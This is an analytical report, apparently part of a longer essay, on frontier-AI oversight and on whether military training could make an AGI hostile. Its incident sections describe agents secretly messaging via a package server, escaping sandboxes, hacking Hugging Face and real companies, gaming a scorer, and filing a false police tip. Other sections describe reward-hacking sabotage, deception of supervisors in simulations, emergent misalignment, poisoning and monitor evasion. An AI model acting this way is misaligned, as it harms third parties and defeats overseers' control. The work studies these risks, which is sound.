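### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, tests frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The report covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part voluntarily. In the autumn METR looked at Anthropic more closely.

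Anthropic argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

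Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low matters more than the agreement. If the risk was low because the model was trained well, the same methods might keep it low for the next few models. But if the model was just too weak to be dangerous, that protection ends when somebody builds a stronger one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how fast that protection is weakening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index of test scores, was growing 1.9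 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is commercial, but arguably also concerns safety, since helping rivals go faster would leave everyone less time. METR was still able to disclose that there were redactions and describe the kind of evidence removed.

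A smaller episode shows what readers of only the public version can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding it seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models,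 not on what it had observed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review. However, METR took no payment for the November work beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, though the review's conclusions were unflattering. These facts suggest that METR can criticise Anthropic honestly, but not that it could stop Anthropic from doing anything.

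### Models that acted on real systems

The most serious known incident began during training at OpenAI in May 2026. Many copies of a research model were practising in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another. But they could reach a server that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one copy left a note there asking the others for a missing file. The copies began using the server to exchange messages. Two weeks later, one found a way to make the server fetch pages from the internet.

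One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a server outage in early July did not know about the message board, so they repaired the server and restarted the tests. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt server was ready, agents had a new board and internet access again.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which requires breaking into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they counted 1,200 agents on the board. Of these, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating.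 They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not check whether answers were honestly earned.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. A few refused to take part. One stopped after writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but resumed when another agent posted "GO".

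Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI had software that could monitor a model's written reasoning, but had not run it on the tests involving these agents. It later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

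This behaviour is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights because these seemed useful for passing a test, not because anyone had trained them to dislike Hugging Face. The incident weakens the hope that ordinary commercial training gives models enough restraint to make such behaviour rare. It isn't evidence that the agents would have resisted being switched off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening.

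OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. Three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The instructions told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.
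- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

At first Anthropic considered three cybersecurity incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later it also named two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth case from January that the first search had missed.

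The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in testing.

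In one incident that did not involve a hacking test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July. It had been inventing and performing sample tasks on random web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic told the police about it in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in and making purchases but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

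| Incident | How long detection took | Who disclosed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in (11 to 20 July) | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory for its strongest models |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Up to three months (April to 24 July) | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic paused hacking tests and some training, and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts |
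| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a fourth organisation's systems | About seven months (January to August) | Anthropic, 9 September | Anthropic searched 481 million more records and found nothing else as severe |
| Mythos 5 acts outside a British test | The institute, not Anthropic, noticed | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | The institute stopped giving models internet access as standard in hacking tests |
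| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | Less than 12 weeks (18 July to 7 October at the latest) | Anthropic, 9 October | Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations |

### Legal duties

American companies face a few state laws written for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The revenue test alone would seem to exclude a government laboratory. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first in any state to require annual independent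 audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so the embarrassment of a violation would probably harm it more than the fine.

Deadlines for reporting known incidents would have made little difference to the summer's break-ins, because most of the delay came before the companies knew about them. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack, and Anthropic did so six days after finding its first three cases. Under the Illinois audit requirement, companies will no longer be able to choose whether anyone examines them, but auditors will still have to find problems that the companies' own staff missed for months.

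### Attempts to slow down together

When one company pauses alone, its rivals can use the time to catch up. OpenAI said its pause came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Several people in the industry have therefore asked for a joint slowdown. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on the speed of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that every frontier company give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that others could verify its promises. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did.

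Competition law complicates any such agreement, because rivals who jointly hold back better products can look like a cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

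The most specific proposal came from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means a better model.

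Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because both companies traced part of the summer's misbehaviour to reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity could encourage the kind of training that had just gone wrong. Still, the two competitors were publicly discussing how to measure a limit on their own products, even though the antitrust suit might have been expected to discourage this.

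### Whether the scrutiny worked

Disclosure helped companies find problems. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's admission, those break-ins might still be unknown. Many reports had also described the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal test answers, until outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had the answers.

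The investigators worked within limits that the companies set. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the message board dated from May. METR wants more access in future investigations, including the ability to run the models involved and search their training data, according to The Decoder. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own 37-page report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

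Scrutiny did much worse at preventing accidents. In the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, the models had done all or most of the damage before anyone at the company understood what was happening. The companies then made real and sometimes expensive repairs. Learning from accidents works only if people survive them and can still correct the system, and the systems that matter for extinction are those whose first serious failure could kill everyone or leave people unable to correct them.

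On this evidence, a military developer could match the companies at noticing problems early without being very careful, but it would find it harder to match them at disclosing problems afterwards. The companies' advantage in disclosure is itself hard to measure, because the public record covers only companies that looked for problems and chose to publish what they found. Even a company that looks can miss problems, as Anthropic's first search missed a case that was already six months old.

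## Training a system to defeat an enemy

A defence ministry would give an AGI an adversary-directed objective, meaning a goal of defeating, deceiving or killing a named enemy while protecting its own side. It would want some behaviour that companies try to train out of their models when they find it, such as breaking into other organisations' computers, as long as the target was the enemy. One of the main arguments against military development is that training an AGI to deceive, disable or kill opponents is more likely than commercial training to make it indifferent or hostile to people in general.

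Training a system to defeat an enemy could raise the risk of human extinction in three ways. The training could succeed and produce a system whose intended goal is lethal. Harmful behaviour could spread beyond its intended targets. Or the system could learn the wrong boundary between enemies and the people it should protect.

A system that learned exactly the intended goal would be hostile only to the enemy and, as in the toy example, would be more likely to commit an atrocity than to cause extinction. Its skills are a more general worry. An enemy will try to jam, hack, mislead and destroy the system, so its developers have to teach it to notice and defeat such attempts. Those skills would also make it harder for its own side to stop if its goals turned out to be wrong. But the skills increase the risk of extinction mainly if the goals are bad, so most of the argument depends on whether training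 against an enemy also produces bad goals.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best evidence that the effects of harmful training can spread is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples becomes broadly harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a safety nonprofit, discovered it by accident and reported it in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without warning the user. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples, meaning they trained the finished models a little further. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

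The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked it for code. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected these wider effects, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

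When the researchers asked the model for its wish, it said in one of its answers that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. A hostile-sounding sentence is weak evidence of a goal. Most of the model's answers were still normal, and it refused to give a recipe for napalm.

### Why a legitimate purpose matters

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reused. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests.

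The insecure code was the same in both cases, so its content alone cannot explain the misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the misalignment depends on whether the assistant's behaviour makes sense without malicious intent. A teacher's request for a flawed example gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. Without such a reason, slipping a security hole into a stranger's program suggests malice.

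Military training would usually present force as lawful, so it would resemble this control in one respect. Its examples would show the system carrying out a commander's authorised order against a legitimate target. If a stated purpose is enough to stop harmful behaviour from spreading, a defence ministry could teach an AGI to fight without making it hostile to people in general.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the protection is incomplete. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate-purpose dataset, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They then put the same questions inside a request that mentioned preparing class materials and said the answer was for legitimate purposes only. Misaligned answers rose to 7.1 percent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The effect was very small in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent. The researchers call this conditional misalignment,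 because the model behaves well until something in the prompt resembles the harmful part of its training.

A military system would spend all day receiving prompts that resemble its military training and orders that come with assurances of lawfulness, while a public chatbot would receive such prompts only occasionally. A safety test made up of ordinary questions could therefore miss misalignment that the system would show in the field.

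The control also differs from war in that the teacher gets what she asked for and nobody is hurt, whereas a commander's order may kill someone. Models that Betley's team fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, are a closer comparison. They served the user in ways that could harm other people, but Quanta reports that they gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. This is mildly good news for a military developer, because training a model to obey harmful requests openly seems to affect its other behavior less than training it to betray its user.

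If the pattern in these experiments holds, training an AGI to deceive could damage its general behaviour more than training it to choose targets, even though choosing targets sounds worse. A system that poses as a colleague to an enemy officer betrays the person it is talking to, much as the insecure-code model did. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two kinds of training.

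### What causes the spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a toxic persona, in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. On this account, the model has already learned an unpleasant character from human writing, and the harmful examples bring it out.

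Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. The trained model's answers tended to be less misaligned for prompts that were farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would mean that misalignment always fell as distance increased). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the effect by about half on average.

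If Wang and colleagues are right, the effect of military training depends largely on whether the examples evoke a disciplined officer or a murderer. If Li and colleagues are right, the damage should be worst in situations that resemble the training. A model trained on combat might still give good gardening advice, but an attempt to shut down a misaligned AGI might closely resemble the combat examples, because it is also a conflict with people who want to stop the system.

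In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider the cause still open, because the competing explanations rest on different models and data. They also criticise the usual tests, which often use about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten, and in which a loss of ability can look like malice. Their own benchmark uses 3,202 items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and anti-human sentiment. They applied it to 8 models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A model that flatters its users poses much less risk of extinction than one that wants to be rid of people, so Betley's 20 percent does not mean a 20 percent chance that an AGI would be hostile.

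### Larger models and training by reward

Wang and colleagues found that the effect generally grew with model size, once models were large enough to answer coherently, though *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models as small as half a billion parameters. The trend with size is discouraging because an AGI would presumably be more capable than GPT-4o, the largest model in the OpenAI comparison.

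Most of these experiments taught models to copy harmful answers. An AGI that learned to fight would probably also learn by reinforcement, for instance by playing millions of simulated battles and being rewarded for winning. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler form of reinforcement by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. It too became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training had made little difference in models that learned by copying.

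A military developer might well combine these conditions, since it would want a system that doesn't refuse orders. Removing refusals is not enough to cause general misalignment. Before the harmful training, OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without refusal training scored 7 percent on OpenAI's misalignment test, but only because of bad answers in a few narrow areas.

### Reversing or diluting the damage

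The OpenAI researchers used about 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation and got a similar result on ordinary questions, but a little misalignment returned when they asked for answers in a coding format. A company that discovered harmful training data could delete it and train the model on benign examples, but a defence ministry would have less freedom to do this because it would want the system to remain able and willing to fight.

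A developer could mix the military examples with much more ordinary training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested such mixtures using recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

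Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting harmful training data with clean data can even increase misalignment. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. This data alone had almost no effect. When cheating made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean answers under an ordinary instruction, the share of misaligned answers under the grading-script instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. The share under the ordinary instruction did not change.

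One suggested explanation is that if every example contains both the instruction and the task, the bad behaviour could go with either, and the model tends to link it to the task. If training also includes examples of good behaviour on the same task without the instruction, the model learns to misbehave when it sees the instruction.

The first five rows of the table are results from Dubiński and colleagues, and the last is from Clarke and colleagues:

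| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers when prompts resemble the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
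| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| 20% cheating under a special instruction, 80% clean answers | Qwen3-8B | No change | 15.7% |

If a ministry marked its military examples with a distinctive heading and mixed them with similar civilian tasks, it would supply the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe. No one knows whether the same thing would happen with military content, or in a model hundreds of times larger.

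Screening the data might not solve the problem either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training examples that would make a small research model misaligned and get past a monitor resembling Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. War games are a kind of role-play, and a ministry would have good reasons to train a system on many of them. Claude was searching for harmful data on purpose and could practise against the monitor, so the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary war games are harmful, only that a ministry could not assume its war games were harmless because they had passed a screen.

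### Models adapted for armed forces

Some companies already adapt language models for soldiers. EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for use on devices in the field without a network connection. The intended uses listed in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) include battlefield medicine, combat arms, vehicle maintenance and military planning.

The company later measured how often models refuse military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 31 public models and 3 military ones on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might treat as unsafe. The public models refused between 26 and 98 percent of the questions. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 percent, and the OpenAI model it is based on refused 97.0 percent. A second military model, based on one from the French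 company Mistral, refused 33.8 percent.

Military training had therefore left EdgeRunner 20B's refusals almost unchanged. Light training on military knowledge seems to leave much of the original company's work in place, so military adaptation does not necessarily transform a model's character.

The researchers then modified the model so that it refused only 29 percent of the questions. Its average score fell by 2 percent on military tests and by 2.3 percent on general ones. The largest fall on the general tests was 13 percent, on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Betley's insecure-code models also did badly on TruthfulQA, but the cause here may be lost ability rather than dishonesty. When the researchers read wrong answers from heavily modified versions, they found no major pattern, only more frequent errors in reasoning.

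FitzGerald and colleagues would prefer to build a military model with its own late-stage training, which would omit the refusal examples but keep safety behaviour that doesn't obstruct a mission. They did not test their models for broad misalignment, and no published study seems to have tested whether military training data causes it.

*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* reports the nearest attempt to test such training, a small experiment prompted by the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The experiment, which did not test weapons, fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on sets of 3,000 questions and answers. After training on a set that strongly disregarded privacy, the model gave misaligned answers 11.25 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent before. A set that disregarded privacy less strongly had no effect, and a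 set that encouraged rash autonomous action produced no misaligned answers.

The privacy result is weaker evidence about military systems than it looks. The assistant harmed its own user by giving answers that were incorrect or recommended bad practices, such as leaving two-factor authentication off, whereas a surveillance system would serve its user and harm others. A commercial developer could run a better experiment as easily as a ministry could, by training copies of one model on the same attacks, with lawful orders for some copies and no orders for others, and then testing them all on both civilian and military questions.

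### Learning who counts as an enemy

Present models are poor at telling targets from people they should spare. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests with satellite images and mostly computer-generated drone images. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Many also marked an elementary school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as the testers asked.

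In another test, whenever a model reported people below a drone, a strike followed and the model then saw an image of the aftermath. Most models carried on after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations on its map and saw such images after 20 of its reports.

Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the laws of war, and it tested commercial models, so its results are not evidence against military training. A ministry would have a strong reason to teach its system to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and better data to teach it with, so that system might well confuse the two less often. Such confusion, like mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier, is a failure of recognition. The more important failure for extinction risk would be a system that recognises people correctly but aims to kill the wrong ones.

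The line between legitimate targets and civilians is hard to teach because it does not depend on people's appearance or nationality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out the rules it uses to test models' choices. The laws of war require an attack to have a specific military objective and to bring a military advantage. American doctrine also sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm, called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. A system trained on examples that follow such a threshold might learn that it can trade civilian lives for military gains at some rate. That is still better than giving those lives no weight, as an indifferent system would, but a large enough gain might outweigh them.

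Several different rules can fit the same training examples. Suppose every example of an enemy is an armed soldier in enemy uniform who is resisting the mission. The system could learn any of these rules:

| Rule the system learns | Resisting enemy soldier | Surrendering enemy soldier | Own commander who orders a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack lawful targets | Attacks | Spares | Spares |
| Attack anyone in enemy uniform | Attacks | Attacks | Spares |
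| Attack anyone who obstructs the mission | Attacks | Spares | Attacks |

The examples cover only resisting soldiers, so a system with any of the rules would pass a test based on them. A system that attacks anyone in enemy uniform would commit war crimes. One that attacks anyone who obstructs the mission poses a greater extinction risk, because anyone on Earth might obstruct the mission, including the people trying to correct the system. Developers could add examples of surrender and of orders to halt, but they would have to think of every important case in advance.

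Clarke and colleagues produced a simple version of this error in a program that recognises handwritten digits. They put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also supplied correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the program began to read other patched digits as 7 too, and its error rate for 5, 6, 8 and 9 rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. The program had learned to treat the patch as the sign of a 7. A system could similarly learn to treat some incidental feature of enemy soldiers, such as carrying a radio, as the sign of an enemy.

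### Soldiers do not turn on everyone

Armies teach millions of people to kill, and most of them come home and live peacefully with their neighbours. A soldier can shoot at an enemy in the morning and treat a wounded prisoner in the afternoon. If people can keep lawful killing separate from the rest of their behaviour, perhaps an AGI could too.

People begin military training after years of attachment to others, and they share the needs of the civilians they are supposed to protect. A language model has no childhood or family, but it has learned from a great deal of human writing about soldiers and murderers, and the legitimate-purpose control suggests that models respond to the difference. The effects of training in restraint might also spread to other behaviour, as the effects of harmful training do. *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a Harvard course project, reports preliminary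 signs that training a model on good answers about bioethics improves its answers about environmental policy. According to Qureshi, Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, also thinks that narrow good training may lead to broader good behaviour. Training a military model to accept surrenders and refuse unlawful orders might likewise improve its behaviour more broadly.

But the comparison with people failed in the case of emergent misalignment itself. Few people would expect a programmer who spent a month writing insecure code for an employer to start praising Hitler, and the experts surveyed before Betley's paper did not expect it of a model. Also, when individual soldiers turn on their own side, other soldiers can stop them. Copies of one AGI would have the same training, so if one had learned the wrong lesson, the others probably would have too.

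### A weapon has to obey

Commanders do not want a weapon that chooses its own targets against orders. A military developer should therefore want its AGI to be correctable, meaning that authorised people can change its goals or switch it off. This incentive may be stronger for a military than for a company, because a weapon that does not follow orders might kill its owners.

But developers can want a system to be correctable and still fail to make it so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, which neither company wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played military and political decision-makers. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found unprompted deception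 and nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. However, the crises were imaginary, and the models had no special training to obey a chain of command, which a military developer would presumably provide.

An enemy will try to switch a military AGI off, send it false orders and change its goals. Its developers therefore have to let its commanders correct it while making it as hard as possible for anyone else to do so. If the system misjudges who is giving an order, or comes to treat a new government as an impostor, it will resist its owners as it was trained to resist the enemy. Companies face a milder version of this problem, because they want their models to ignore instructions from hackers, but they don't usually need a product to keep working while somebody is trying to destroy it. This difference hardly matters for current chatbots,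 since their owners can shut down the computers they run on. An AGI able to defend itself against a hostile state might be able to prevent its owners from doing that.

### Companies also reward deception and winning

The strongest argument for a smaller difference between military and commercial training is that commercial training also teaches models to cheat and to beat opponents. Companies train and test models on hacking tasks, and Anthropic's experiment with flawed tasks produced a model that attacked other organisations in simulations. Evans told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about AI risk, that an earlier Anthropic model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage real code for safety research. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks had a narrower effect, increasing deception and the sabotage of oversight without causing broad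 misalignment.

This evidence applies to AGI better than the comparison with soldiers does, because companies will probably train AGI in similar ways. It also suggests that commercial training could be worse than military training in one respect. A model that cheats on a task is usually doing something its developers have forbidden, or at least haven't asked for, and this kind of hidden wrongdoing seems to spread most to other behavior. Using force under an open and lawful order is more like writing insecure code because a teacher asked for it.

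To build an AGI rather than a targeting program, a military developer would need the same enormous supply of coding, research and planning tasks as a company, and some of those tasks would also reward cheating. It would have to train the system to defeat an enemy as well. A company can treat every case of deception by its model as an error, but a military would have to stop the model from deceiving its own side while keeping its ability to deceive the enemy.

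## Secrecy and the loss of outside scrutiny

If a defence ministry accidentally taught its AGI to treat anyone who obstructed a mission as an enemy, somebody would have to notice before the system became too powerful to correct. Outside scrutiny, which is examination of a system or project by people its developer does not control, gives companies some help in finding such flaws. A secret military project would get much less of it, so a dangerous flaw might be more likely to go uncorrected. But secrecy would also make the system harder to steal or copy, and a developer with no rival close behind has more time for safety work.

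A project can hide things from four groups of people, and the Manhattan Project hid things from all four. It can hide its existence or its abilities from the public. It can refuse independent experts access to the model, even if everybody knows the model exists. It can avoid telling legislators what they are paying for. And it can divide its staff into compartments, so that people working on one part don't know what their colleagues on another part have found.

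### How a flaw could survive

Shutting out independent experts reduces the number of people looking for flaws. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether a secret AGI could be trusted. He expects a similarly small group of company leaders and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo would rather give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model a company is still using internally.

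A simple calculation shows how much the number of reviewers could matter. If each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*. The last column assumes that one flaw in ten is of a kind nobody yet knows how to detect.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that the flaw survives | Chance if one flaw in ten is undetectable |
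|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 77% |
| 300 | 5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 10% |

With these made-up figures, most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred reviewers. A ministry could get that benefit by giving security clearances to a few hundred outsiders, without making anything public. But the reviewers have to be independent, because colleagues who share a method and a boss tend to miss the same things.

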